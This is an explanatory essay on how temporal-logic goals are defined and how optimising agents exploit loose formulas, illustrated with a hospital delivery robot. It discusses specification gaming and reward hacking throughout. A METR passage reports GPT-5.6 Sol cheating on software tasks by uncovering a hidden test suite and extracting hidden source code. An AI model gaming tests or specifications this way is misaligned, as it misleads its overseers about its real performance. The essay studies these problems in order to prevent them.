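# The formal meaning of temporal goals and how optimising agents exploit it

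## What a temporal formula says and what an optimising agent does with it

A temporal goal is a requirement about when or how often something happens, such as that a valve must always stay shut or that a courier must eventually arrive. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such requirements exactly. Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to verify programs. Researchers now also use its formulas as goals for artificial agents, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns a higher score. A formula used as a goal must express the designer's purpose more fully than one used for verification. Someone has already built the program being verified with a purpose in mind, whereas a learning agent searches for any behaviour that satisfies the formula, so the designer's purpose guides the search only as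 far as the formula expresses it.

Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic into computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run without end and so can't be judged correct by a final answer. Users want an operating system to respond to every request. Pnueli used two operators, F for "at some time from now on" and G for "at all times from now on", and wrote this requirement as G(p → F q), meaning that whenever p is true, q will eventually be true. The abstract of *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) describes Pnueli's logic as based on the single notion "forever" and lists "next" and "until" among the operators his successors added. Adding those two gives linear temporal logic, or LTL.

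### Traces and operators

Picture a hospital robot that carries doses of medicine from a dock to the wards. Three propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step, describe it:

- r: someone is requesting a dose
- d: the robot is handing over a dose
- k: the robot is docked

A trace lists, in order, the propositions that are true at each time step of one run. For example, {k, r} is a step at which the robot is docked and someone is requesting a dose, and {} is a step at which all three propositions are false. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces (a variant, LTLf, covers finite traces). In the traces below, the last step shown repeats forever.

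The labelling function determines which propositions count as true. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map L from each state of the world to a set of propositions. A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … becomes the labelled run L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula's truth depends only on that labelled run. If the value of d comes from a sensor in the gripper, dropping a dose on the floor and placing it in a nurse's hand may produce the same label, in which case no formula over r, d and k can distinguish them.

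A proposition is true at step i when it is in the set at step i, and "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings. The table gives the truth conditions of the temporal operators. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0.

| Operator | True at step i when | Example | Satisfying trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G φ, always | φ is true at every step j ≥ i | G k | {k} | {k} {} {k} |
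| F φ, eventually | φ is true at some step j ≥ i | F d | {k} {} {d} {k} | {k} |
| X φ, next | φ is true at step i + 1 | X d | {k, r} {d} {k} | {d} {k} |
| φ U ψ, until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to j − 1 | k U r | {k} {k} {r} {d} {k} | {k} |
| φ W ψ, weak until | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i | k W r | {k} | {k} {} {r} {k} |

The last two rows differ when no request ever comes and the robot stays docked for the whole run. That trace satisfies k W r but fails k U r, because U requires its second condition to hold at some point. Patients and nurses control r, so a designer who writes U where W would do makes the robot's success depend on them. Once r has held, neither formula constrains the robot, which may dock or wander from that step on.

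In ordinary English, "eventually" may or may not include now. Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, which is why the table has j ≥ i and not j > i. This choice affects longer formulas such as G(r → F d), "every request eventually gets a handover". If a second person makes a request at the same step that the robot hands a dose to the first, that handover counts as the answer to both requests.

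### The set of traces and the agent's score

Each temporal formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it. Similarly, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set. A sequence is either in the set or not, and no member is better than another.

The set of sequences that satisfy F d is very large. With three propositions, a time step can take 2³ = 8 forms, and d is false in four of them. So only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ten-step beginnings contains no handover. Any sequence that starts with one of the others satisfies F d, whatever comes next.

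An agent given F d maximises the probability of satisfying it. A trace scores 1 if it is in the set of traces that satisfy F d and 0 otherwise, so the score of a policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) is the probability that its trace is in the set. In the trace {k} {d} {k} {k, r}, the robot hands a dose to whoever is nearest at step 1, before anyone has asked, then returns to the dock and stays there while a request goes unanswered for ever. This trace scores 1, but so do a prompt delivery to the right patient and a trace in which the robot waits ten million steps before delivering, so the agent is indifferent among them. Gaming is therefore possible wherever the set contains a trace that the designer would reject and the agent can bring about.

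A formula causes a worse problem than indifference when it excludes traces that the designer would accept, because the agent then has a reason to misbehave. Suppose that nobody requests a dose in one run out of ten. A robot that waits for a request and then delivers satisfies F d with probability 0.9. A robot that presses a dose on the first person it meets satisfies F d with probability 1, assuming it always meets someone, so the optimiser chooses this behaviour.

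The obvious repair is G(r → F d), which excludes the trace with the ignored request and no longer penalises the robot for a quiet night. It still allows unrequested handovers, though, and any finite delay. Pnueli mentioned the question of whether a system responds within microseconds or seconds, but left it aside. A designer can keep adding conjuncts, and each one can only shrink the set of allowed traces. But the designer cannot tell from the logic when that set contains only acceptable traces, because the logic's only description of what is acceptable is the formula the designer wrote.

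### Safety and liveness

The kind of bad trace left in the set depends a good deal on the type of property. The two basic types are safety properties, which informally prohibit something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good. By Alpern and Schneider's standard definitions, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and a liveness property if every finite beginning of any trace has some continuation in P.

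The formula k W r defines a safety property, because once the robot has left the dock without a request, as in {k} {}, no later step can undo the violation. The formula F d defines a liveness property, because a dose may still come after any number of steps without one. G(r → F d) is also a liveness property, for the same reason.

Many useful properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, and Alpern and Schneider chose "until" as their example. In the robot's terms, k U r combines the prohibition k W r with the demand F r. They proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their construction, the safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property is the set of all traces except those that the safety property admits and P does not. For k U r, the safety property is k W r. The only traces that k W r admits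 and k U r does not are those in which the robot stays docked for ever and no request comes, so the liveness property is the set of all other traces, or F(r ∨ ¬k), where ∨ means "or".

An optimiser can exploit the two halves in different ways. It can often satisfy a safety property easily by doing nothing. For example, a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies k W r, along with any ban on handing doses to the wrong people. However, every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, so a monitor can catch it and a trainer can attach a penalty to it.

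Idleness cannot satisfy liveness properties in this way, but these properties set no deadline. One more step of delay is never a violation, because the robot could still deliver later. A robot that postpones delivery for ever does violate the property, but no finite observation can show this. This limits learning, because every training run is finite. A finite run can confirm F d, but it can neither confirm nor refute G(r → F d), because the robot might afterwards answer all further requests or leave the next one open for ever. Since the learner would never receive a verdict on this formula, the designer has to supply a substitute signal that arrives during training, and the agent then optimises the substitute.

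### Specification gaming and reward hacking

What the robot does with F d is called specification gaming, a term from work on reward functions, the numerical scores that drive reinforcement learning. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, putting its bottom face on top, instead of doing the harder task of picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

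Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification, not the learning algorithm, and argued that correct specifications become more important as algorithms improve. A weak optimiser may never find the intricate solution that a slight mistake in the specification permits, and so may stay close to what the designer meant, while a stronger one may find it. Whether an unexpected solution is undesirable or welcome, as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was, depends on what the designer wanted, and they conceded that they had no objective way to tell the two apart.

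*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking mathematically. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

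The quiet-night example has this form if we replace returns with probabilities of satisfaction, because pressing a dose on a stranger raises the score from 0.9 to 1 and makes the outcome worse. The trace with the ignored request does not have this form on its own, because it only ties with good behaviour and the definition requires a strict reversal. Specification gaming is therefore the broader of the two notions.

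Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. This result is very strong partly because their definition is very strict, as they acknowledged. A hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and their result covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action, whereas the truth of a temporal formula can depend on the whole history. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects their standard for a safe proxy as too restrictive. Under the alternative definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable when the policy optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than a given reference policy. This is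 closer to what a hospital would worry about, which is whether the optimised robot does worse than the arrangement it replaced.

A June 2026 report by METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, shows how much gaming can distort a measurement. METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It counts a score as cheating if the model gained it by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

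METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
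| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Even so, the first and last rows differ more than twentyfold, depending on whether success means passing the scorer or solving the task as intended. Although no temporal formula was involved, "the submission eventually passes the tests" is a goal of the form F p with an exact meaning, and the exploits were aimed at meeting it.

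### Prevention, or only a fixed meaning

There are two views of what temporal logic can do about agents gaming their goals. The first is that agents do this because designers write the goals in loose or improvised terms, so a language with exact semantics removes the cause. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) opens with the problem of reward hacking and offers a temporal logic as the remedy. Its criticism of handmade rewards is sound. Such a reward typically adds up several terms, such as one for reaching the slot of a toaster and one for keeping clear of its casing, and which behaviour the sum favours depends on weights that the designer tuned by hand. In the paper's logic, the reward comes automatically from the formula, and a value above zero guarantees that the run satisfies the formula.

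Exactness also makes it possible to check a goal by algorithm, an advantage that goes back to Pnueli. For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether every request gets a response, but it can't do the same for an instruction like "be helpful to the nurses". In outline, the algorithm deletes all states in which the response occurs, then looks for an endless path through the remaining states that starts from a request and treats all the system's processes fairly. If it finds one, the system can leave a request unanswered.

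The second position is that a formal language fixes the meaning of whatever the designer wrote, mistakes included. The Lego reward fits this view better than the first, because the height of the bottom face was unambiguous. If the goal were rewritten as F h, where h is true when that face is above a given height, its meaning would be clear, and flipping the block would still satisfy it.

Hahn and colleagues call formal specifications "unambiguous and intuitive", but they also state that nobody can eliminate specification gaming beforehand. They add that detecting it can reveal constraints the designer left out. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected rewards for hitting targets, and the designers had assumed that it would also try to finish the race. The proposed fix makes those rewards conditional on the boat eventually finishing. This is a liveness condition, so it excludes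 a boat that circles forever but allows one that circles for a very long time before crossing the line.

The disagreement is about what causes gaming. If the main cause is vague criteria, formulas should prevent most of it. If the main cause is the gap between what designers want and what they think to write down, a formula makes the goal easier to inspect, but the designer still has to close the gap. Experiments can provide evidence on this only if they judge the agent by something other than the formula. Li and colleagues found that their agents learned better policies from temporal-logic rewards than from handmade ones, but they graded all the policies by how well each satisfied the temporal formula, so their test could not detect a formula that missed the point of the task.

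## Getting from an English requirement to a formula

Even researchers who work with temporal logic often write formulas that don't match the intended requirement. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying the problem after two of them heard a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students and researchers in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team kept those that drew the most revealing wrong answers. In the later rounds, they put these questions to 57 students, to 29 researchers and to 11 students who reasoned aloud. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the field of proving mathematically that programs behave correctly.

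The questions concerned very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Respondents judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, put formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. For the last task, the team accepted any formula with the same meaning as the expected one. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the survey to LTLf and to new groups, including 24 respondents reached through an expert symposium on finite-trace logics in AI.

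| Study | Respondents | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 2022 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 | 11 students reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 2024 | 22 students on an LTLf course | 16% | 21% |
| 2024 | 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 2024 | 24 symposium respondents | 20% | 34% |
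| 2024 | 31 students before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 2024 | 24 students after one lecture | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the groups answered different sets of questions. The symposium respondents also had just 15 minutes on the first day, and only ten finished in that time.

Respondents did not have the software that engineers use to check a system against a formula. It would catch some mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it misses any mistake the system and the formula share. A learning agent normally shares the formula's mistakes, because its behaviour comes from the formula.

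### Common mistakes and how an optimiser could use them

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", which happened 64 times in the last three rounds of the 2022 study. In the hospital robot example, this is like meaning G(r → F d), "every request eventually gets a handover", but writing r → F d. Without the G, the formula covers only a request made at step 0. If nobody is requesting a dose when the run begins, the formula is true whatever happens next, so the robot can ignore every later request and still get a perfect score.

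An author can also leave out a G inside the formula. Suppose the robot must stay docked for good once the fire alarm has sounded. If a means that the alarm is sounding, the requirement is G(a → G k). The formula G(a → k) would allow the robot to drive out whenever the alarm stops.

Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, read the "until" formula x U y as allowing y never to happen, which is the meaning of W. Someone who reads it this way will write k U r but mean k W r. Since k U r is false on a night with no request, an optimiser that can influence r gains by provoking one, perhaps by bumping into a call button. The opposite mistake, writing W when U is meant, is worse for the patient. Suppose the robot must stay away from the dock until it has handed over its dose. The formula ¬k U d requires the handover, but ¬k W d also lets the robot roam the corridors for ever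 with the dose on board.

Other respondents believed that x has to stop when y begins. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides from March 2026 by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, illustrates this with the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would take it to mean that the motor stops on arrival, which is on U (¬on ∧ dest). The formula on U dest doesn't require the motor to stop. An agent with this formula may keep its motor running after it arrives, and will do so if stopping carries any penalty. The English word "until" doesn't settle whether x must stop, since "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't require the robot to leave at that moment.

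Students and experts also misread "eventually". F G k, "eventually always docked", allows the robot to dock and leave any number of times before it docks for good. Some respondents thought it required the robot to stay docked from the first time it docks, but the formula for that is ¬k U G k.

The same belief causes mistakes when people try to write "exactly once". In the 2024 study, eight of the 24 wrong answers came from the symposium, and 14 people wrote a formula of the form F(d ∧ X G ¬d), "at some point there is a handover and none after it". They expected F to refer to the first handover, but it can refer to any handover, including the last. A robot that gives the same patient five doses and then stops satisfies the formula.

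All these mistakes, except the U that should have been a W, enlarge the set of allowed traces. Mistakes that loosen the formula are hard to notice because the agent gets a perfect score, whereas a formula that is too strict produces failing runs, which somebody will look into.

### Patterns and restricted English

One way to avoid such mistakes is not to compose formulas from scratch. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected requirements that people had written for real and academic systems and sorted the recurring ones into patterns. Among these are absence (something never happens), existence, universality, response and precedence. The author chooses a pattern and then a scope, the stretch of the run over which the pattern applies. The scopes make the difference between one formula and another quite visible, as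 in these versions of "no handover":

| Scope | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | The robot never hands over a dose | G ¬d |
| Before r | No handover before the first request | F r → (¬d U r) |
| After a | No handover once the alarm has sounded | G(a → G ¬d) |
| Between a and k | No handover between an alarm and the next docking | G((a ∧ ¬k ∧ F k) → (¬d U k)) |
| After a until k | No handover after an alarm until the robot docks | G((a ∧ ¬k) → (¬d W k)) |

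The last two requirements sound almost alike but differ when the robot never docks again. "Between" needs both ends of the interval, so if no docking follows the alarm, there is no ban. The robot controls k, so an agent that gains from handovers can escape the ban by staying out of the dock. "After a until k" closes this loophole. Patterns spare the author the work of nesting operators. Instead of checking brackets, the author can ask whether the ban applies if the robot never docks again, but still has to think of that question.

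NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) fixes the English as well. The author fills in a sentence with set fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response, such as "When r the robot shall eventually satisfy d", and FRET turns it into a formula. Every sentence has one meaning, but not necessarily the one its author expects. FRET reads "when r" as "at each step where r becomes true", including a run that starts with r true. Our example therefore becomes

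(r → F d) ∧ G((¬r ∧ X r) → X F d).

If somebody on a busy ward is always waiting, r is true at every step. Under FRET's formula, this is one request, made at step 0, and a single handover satisfies it. G(r → F d) requires infinitely many handovers. Neither reading is a mistake. Greenman and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the phrase "Blue will turn on", which some respondents took to require a change from off to on, and they classed those answers as reasonable variants. Restricted English helps an author who knows its fixed meaning or reads the explanations that FRET attaches to each sentence.

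### Traces that tell two formulas apart

People can judge whether a particular run is acceptable more easily than whether a formula is right, so it helps to turn questions about formulas into questions about runs. Given two formulas A and B, software can search for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B and for one that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. If neither exists, A and B mean the same thing. For example, let A be G(r → F d) and B be r → F d. A implies B, so no trace satisfies only A, but {k} {k, r} {k} satisfies only B. In this trace, a patient asks for a dose and the robot stays in its dock for ever. An author who is unsure where the G belongs only has to decide whether this run is acceptable.

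*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website that uses traces to teach LTL. The site generates a formula, translates it into English and asks the learner to pick the formula from several options. The wrong options come from rules based on known mistakes, such as deleting a G or an F, or replacing x U y with (G x) U y. A learner who picks a wrong option sees a trace that satisfies either that option or the right formula, but not both. After five or more wrong answers, the site also explains the misconception that best fits them and focuses later questions on it.

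By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. Leaving out "always" was again the most common mistake and accounted for 29% of wrong answers. These figures confirm which mistakes people make, but they don't measure whether practice leads to better formulas at work.

### Translation by language models

Many people will now ask a language model for the formula. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested how well this works on requirements from textbooks, research papers and hand-made examples, including 306 tricky ones. They gave several general-purpose models the English sentence and a list of propositions, then used the program NuSMV to check whether each answer was logically equivalent to the expected formula. The list was necessary because two formulas over different propositions can't be compared.

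The models were better at syntax, such as telling well-formed formulas from malformed ones, than at meaning. Longer prompts with a grammar, definitions and examples generally helped. Asking the models to build the formula as a Python data structure helped substantially, presumably because they then had to decide which operator applies to what. On a further 56 security requirements, where the models had to choose their own propositions, the main source of error was still an operator with the wrong scope.

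A scope error can make a requirement trivial to satisfy. If G applies only to the condition, G(r → F d) becomes (G r) → F d, "if someone is requesting a dose at every step, there will eventually be a handover". A single step without a request makes this formula true, even if the robot never delivers anything.

Danso and colleagues also found that models, particularly those fine-tuned for this task, tended to put logical structure inside propositions instead of expressing it in the formula. In an extreme case, a model might translate "the robot answers every request" as a single proposition p. The formula would be correct in a sense, but the labelling function would have to define everything the formula should have expressed. It is also unsafe to let a model check its own work, since the models sometimes misjudged whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, despite having Python interpreters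 to compute the answer.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that addresses such errors by having the user choose among several candidate formulas. PICK collects perhaps four formulas from one or more language models, generates traces that some of them allow and others don't, and asks the user to accept or reject each trace. An accepted trace gives an upvote to every candidate that allows it and a downvote to every candidate that doesn't. A rejected trace gives a downvote to every candidate that allows it and no vote to the others, so a formula can't be selected merely because the user rejected traces that other candidates allow. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the remaining one needs at least one upvote to be selected.

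Suppose that the candidates for "requests get doses" are G(r → F d), r → F d and F d:

| Trace | Author's verdict | G(r → F d) | r → F d | F d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {k}: a quiet night in the dock | accept | upvote | upvote | downvote |
| {k} {k, r} {k}: the only request goes unanswered | reject | no vote | downvote | no vote |
| {k} {r} {d} {r} {k}: the second request goes unanswered | reject | no vote | downvote | downvote |

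After three verdicts only G(r → F d) is left, and the author has not had to read a formula.

The process can also end with no candidates, in which case the author learns that the models misunderstood the request or that the author's own verdicts conflict. In an experiment with regular expressions (patterns that describe strings of text), one problem had no correct candidate. Of the participants who inspected the candidates directly, 26% noticed this, compared with 66% to 70% of those who used PICK.

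For LTL, Prasad and colleagues report that novices using PICK matched people trained in the subject. According to their slides, the novices knew essentially nothing about LTL, saw only traces, and needed a median of 13 verdicts with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three. This is encouraging, but the candidates were answers that people had given in the earlier surveys. The study therefore shows that novices can sort good formulas from typical human mistakes, but not that a language model will supply a good formula to begin with.

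A finite list of examples also cannot show whether the person labelling them wants a deadline. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* studies when a set of labelled traces fits one formula and no other in its class. It notes that a trace with a long enough wait distinguishes F p from any one formula that says "p within n steps". But ruling out all such formulas would take a new trace for every n. However many traces someone labels for F d, one of the accepted traces has the longest wait for a handover. A formula with that wait as its deadline agrees with all the labels, since the rejected traces contain no handover.

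PICK can also miss gaming, because it looks for traces on which the candidates disagree, and an optimiser may well choose one on which they agree. All three candidates in the table allow the robot to wait a year before it delivers, so comparing them will never reveal that the delay is allowed.

### Planning with several readings at once

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, or the experts disagree. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, let the agent plan without settling on one formula. The agent uses a probability distribution over a finite set of formulas, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is the true specification. The distribution can come from demonstrations. A robot that has only seen people put out the plates before the cutlery can't know whether this order is a rule or a coincidence, so it should give some probability to each.

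A trace scores 1 on a formula that it satisfies and −1 on one that it doesn't. That leaves open how to combine the scores, and Shah and colleagues offer four criteria:

- **Most likely:** use the score on the most probable formula and ignore the rest.
- **Maximum coverage:** add up the scores on all the formulas, without regard to their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** add up the scores on all the formulas, each multiplied by its probability.
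- **Chance constrained:** choose a tolerated probability of failure δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities total at least 1 − δ, and add up the weighted scores on those.

To see the difference, take the instruction "Dock and hand over a dose". People often say "and" when they mean "and then". Suppose the two readings have these probabilities:

- 0.7 for either order: F k ∧ F d
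- 0.3 for docking first: F d ∧ (¬d U k)

The robot is on the ward carrying a dose. If it hands over the dose and then docks, it satisfies only the either-order reading, which is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under minimum regret. If it docks before handing over the dose, it satisfies both readings and earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Shah and colleagues get the same values in an example with the same probabilities. Under "most likely" the two plans tie at 1, so the robot picks the order by chance or convenience.

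Now add a risk. Once the robot has docked, it finds its way back to the patient only with probability q, and otherwise it never delivers and fails both readings. Docking first is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 under minimum regret. It beats the certain 0.4 when q is above 0.7. The other criteria put the threshold elsewhere:

| Criterion | Hand over first | Dock first, q = 0.8 | Dock first, q = 0.6 | Chosen plan |
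|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Hand over first in both cases |
| Maximum coverage | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Dock first in both cases |
| Minimum regret | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Dock first at 0.8, hand over first at 0.6 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Hand over first in both cases |

With δ = 0.1, the chance-constrained criterion keeps both readings and gives the same result as minimum regret. The sentence, the probabilities and the robot are the same in every row, but the patient's chance of getting the dose depends on the choice of criterion, which the designer may have regarded as technical.

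Maximum coverage looks particularly risky when the formulas are not equally credible. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, which conflicts with both, has 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas because it maximises the number satisfied, whereas minimum regret satisfies the third. Shah and colleagues suggest using maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert whose wishes deserve equal weight, where counting formulas makes more sense.

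Another test of the method used a simulated robot that lays a table with eight objects, three of which it has to stack in a fixed order. From 30 demonstrations, an inference program produced a distribution over 25 formulas. The true specification was only the fourth most likely, and the most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints. In 20,000 simulated runs, the agent trained on the most likely formula broke the true constraints 10,080 times, and the minimum-regret agent broke them 3 times. Because it was more cautious, the minimum-regret agent used only 1,962 different orders of placement, compared with the other agent's 10,215. Its planner also had to track 3,025 states instead of 193.

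That result depended on the true specification being among the 25 candidates. The method also handles only formulas that combine a condition a finite trace can refute with one a finite trace can confirm, so it cannot handle G(r → F d). No criterion can separate two traces that satisfy the same formulas. Both readings of "Dock and hand over a dose" allow the robot to dock, wait a year and then deliver, so no choice of probabilities will give the agent a reason to deliver sooner.

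## Deciding whether time ends: finite and infinite traces

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but every run of a real robot stops, whether because its shift ends, its battery runs down, or a trainer cuts off the episode. The designer has to decide what a formula means when the trace has a last step, and that decision can change whether a run satisfies the formula. An agent will optimise whichever meaning the training software uses, even if the designer never knew there was a choice. The traces below stop at the last step shown, unless the interpretation under discussion extends them.

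### LTLf and the two kinds of "next"

The most direct option is to evaluate the formula on the finite trace itself. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied this logic under the name LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. AI researchers had often used LTL formulas on finite traces before, with little discussion of how this changed their meaning. The operators keep their definitions, except that they cover only the steps up to the last one, so whatever F or U requires must happen by then.

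"Next" needs more care, because the last step has no next step. It has two versions:

- **Strong next**, X φ, is true at step i when there is a step i + 1 and φ is true at it.
- **Weak next**, Xw φ, is true at step i when φ is true at step i + 1 or there is no step i + 1.

In LTLf, X is the strong next operator, and the weak version, Xw φ, is ¬X ¬φ. At the last step of a trace, X φ is false and Xw φ is true, whatever φ is. The two are equivalent on infinite traces, so a designer who has only worked with infinite traces may never have had to choose between them.

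Choosing the wrong version can turn a goal into something like its opposite. Suppose the robot should stay docked once it has docked, and the designer writes G(k → X k), which is correct for infinite traces. In LTLf, a robot that is docked at one step must be docked at the next, and so on up to the last step, where X k is false because there is no next step. Only finite traces in which the robot never docks satisfy the formula, so an optimiser will keep it out of the dock. G(k → Xw k) has the intended meaning.

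In a 2024 survey by Greenman and colleagues, mistakes about the length of the trace were the most common type they could identify in answers about finite traces, with 31 cases. For one question, participants had to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). No finite trace with a red light satisfies this formula, because each red light requires another red light two steps later. A typical wrong answer was that the trace must have at least three steps.

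### "Again and again" on a finite trace

On infinite traces, G F k means that the robot is docked infinitely often, and F G k means that from some step on it stays docked. De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that in LTLf both formulas mean only that the robot is docked at the last step.

G F k requires that, for every step, k is true at that step or a later one. No step follows the last one, so k must be true there, and that also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step. F G k requires a step from which k stays true to the end. This again includes the last step, and the last step alone is enough. So a robot told to keep returning to its dock, perhaps so that a pharmacist can check its stock, may stay away until the final step of its shift.

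Sometimes the person writing a goal cares specifically about the last step. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives a peer-review example in which the last step represents a deadline, and every reviewer has evaluated all their submissions by then.

The formula G(r → F d) also keeps a useful meaning in LTLf, namely that every request gets a handover before the run ends. The end of the run acts as a deadline, so a robot that keeps postponing delivery has visibly failed at the last step. Greenman and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, a formula of the form G(r → F d) is enough. Over infinite traces, the formula needs an extra proposition for "melted" and several more conjuncts.

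The deadline can be unfair, though. If somebody asks for a dose at the last step, the robot fails unless it happens to be handing one over at that moment.

### Repeating the last state

Another option is to turn the finite trace into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, describe this as the most common reading in planning, where software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Classical planning assumes that only the plan's actions change the world, so nothing changes after the plan ends.

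One advantage of this reading is that formulas equivalent in LTL remain equivalent, so software can rewrite them as usual. Formulas equivalent in LTL may not be equivalent in LTLf. For example, ¬X k and X ¬k are interchangeable in LTL, but at the last step of a finite trace, ¬X k is true and X ¬k is false.

Bauer and Haslum proved that LTLf gives the same result as repeating the last state forever for every formula without a "next". G F k therefore means only "docked at the end" under either approach, and a patrol is impossible. The patrol goal, G F k ∧ G F ¬k, requires the robot to keep docking and keep leaving, so k would have to be both true and false at the last step.

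Assuming that the world stands still after a run ends works badly for a hospital. If the run ends with {k}, repeating that step means assuming that nobody will ever ask for a dose again. If it ends with {d}, the robot keeps handing over a dose for ever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, consider repetition suitable when propositions describe states, as k does. When propositions describe actions, as d does, they find it more natural to append an "end" event that repeats for ever while all other propositions are false.

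### Runs that somebody cut off

In all these readings the run is complete. But a run may also stop because an engineer stopped watching, as when a simulation of a chip halts after a fixed number of steps. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, dealt with this case. They wanted engineers to be able to keep one formula for every method of checking it, without changing U to W just because a simulation might be too short. Instead, the engineer chooses how to treat doubt:

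- **Weak view:** the formula is true if nothing has yet gone wrong. F d is true of every finite trace, and G k is true if k has held so far.
- **Strong view:** the formula is true only if the trace already contains all the evidence needed. F d requires a handover, and G k is false of every finite trace.
- **Neutral view:** the formula has its LTLf meaning, so F d requires a handover and G k requires k at every step of the trace.

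A formula true in the strong view is also true in the neutral view, and one true in the neutral view is also true in the weak view. The three views are equivalent on infinite traces. Eisner and colleagues recommend the strong view for tests that should continue until they have confirmed the correct output. The weak view is for a monitor that runs alongside a test but does not control how long the test runs.

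Neither the weak nor the strong view works as a training signal for G(r → F d). Every finite run satisfies the formula in the weak view, even one in which the robot ignores every request, while no finite run satisfies it in the strong view. Only the neutral view distinguishes a robot that has answered all requests from one that hasn't, by treating the cut-off as a deadline.

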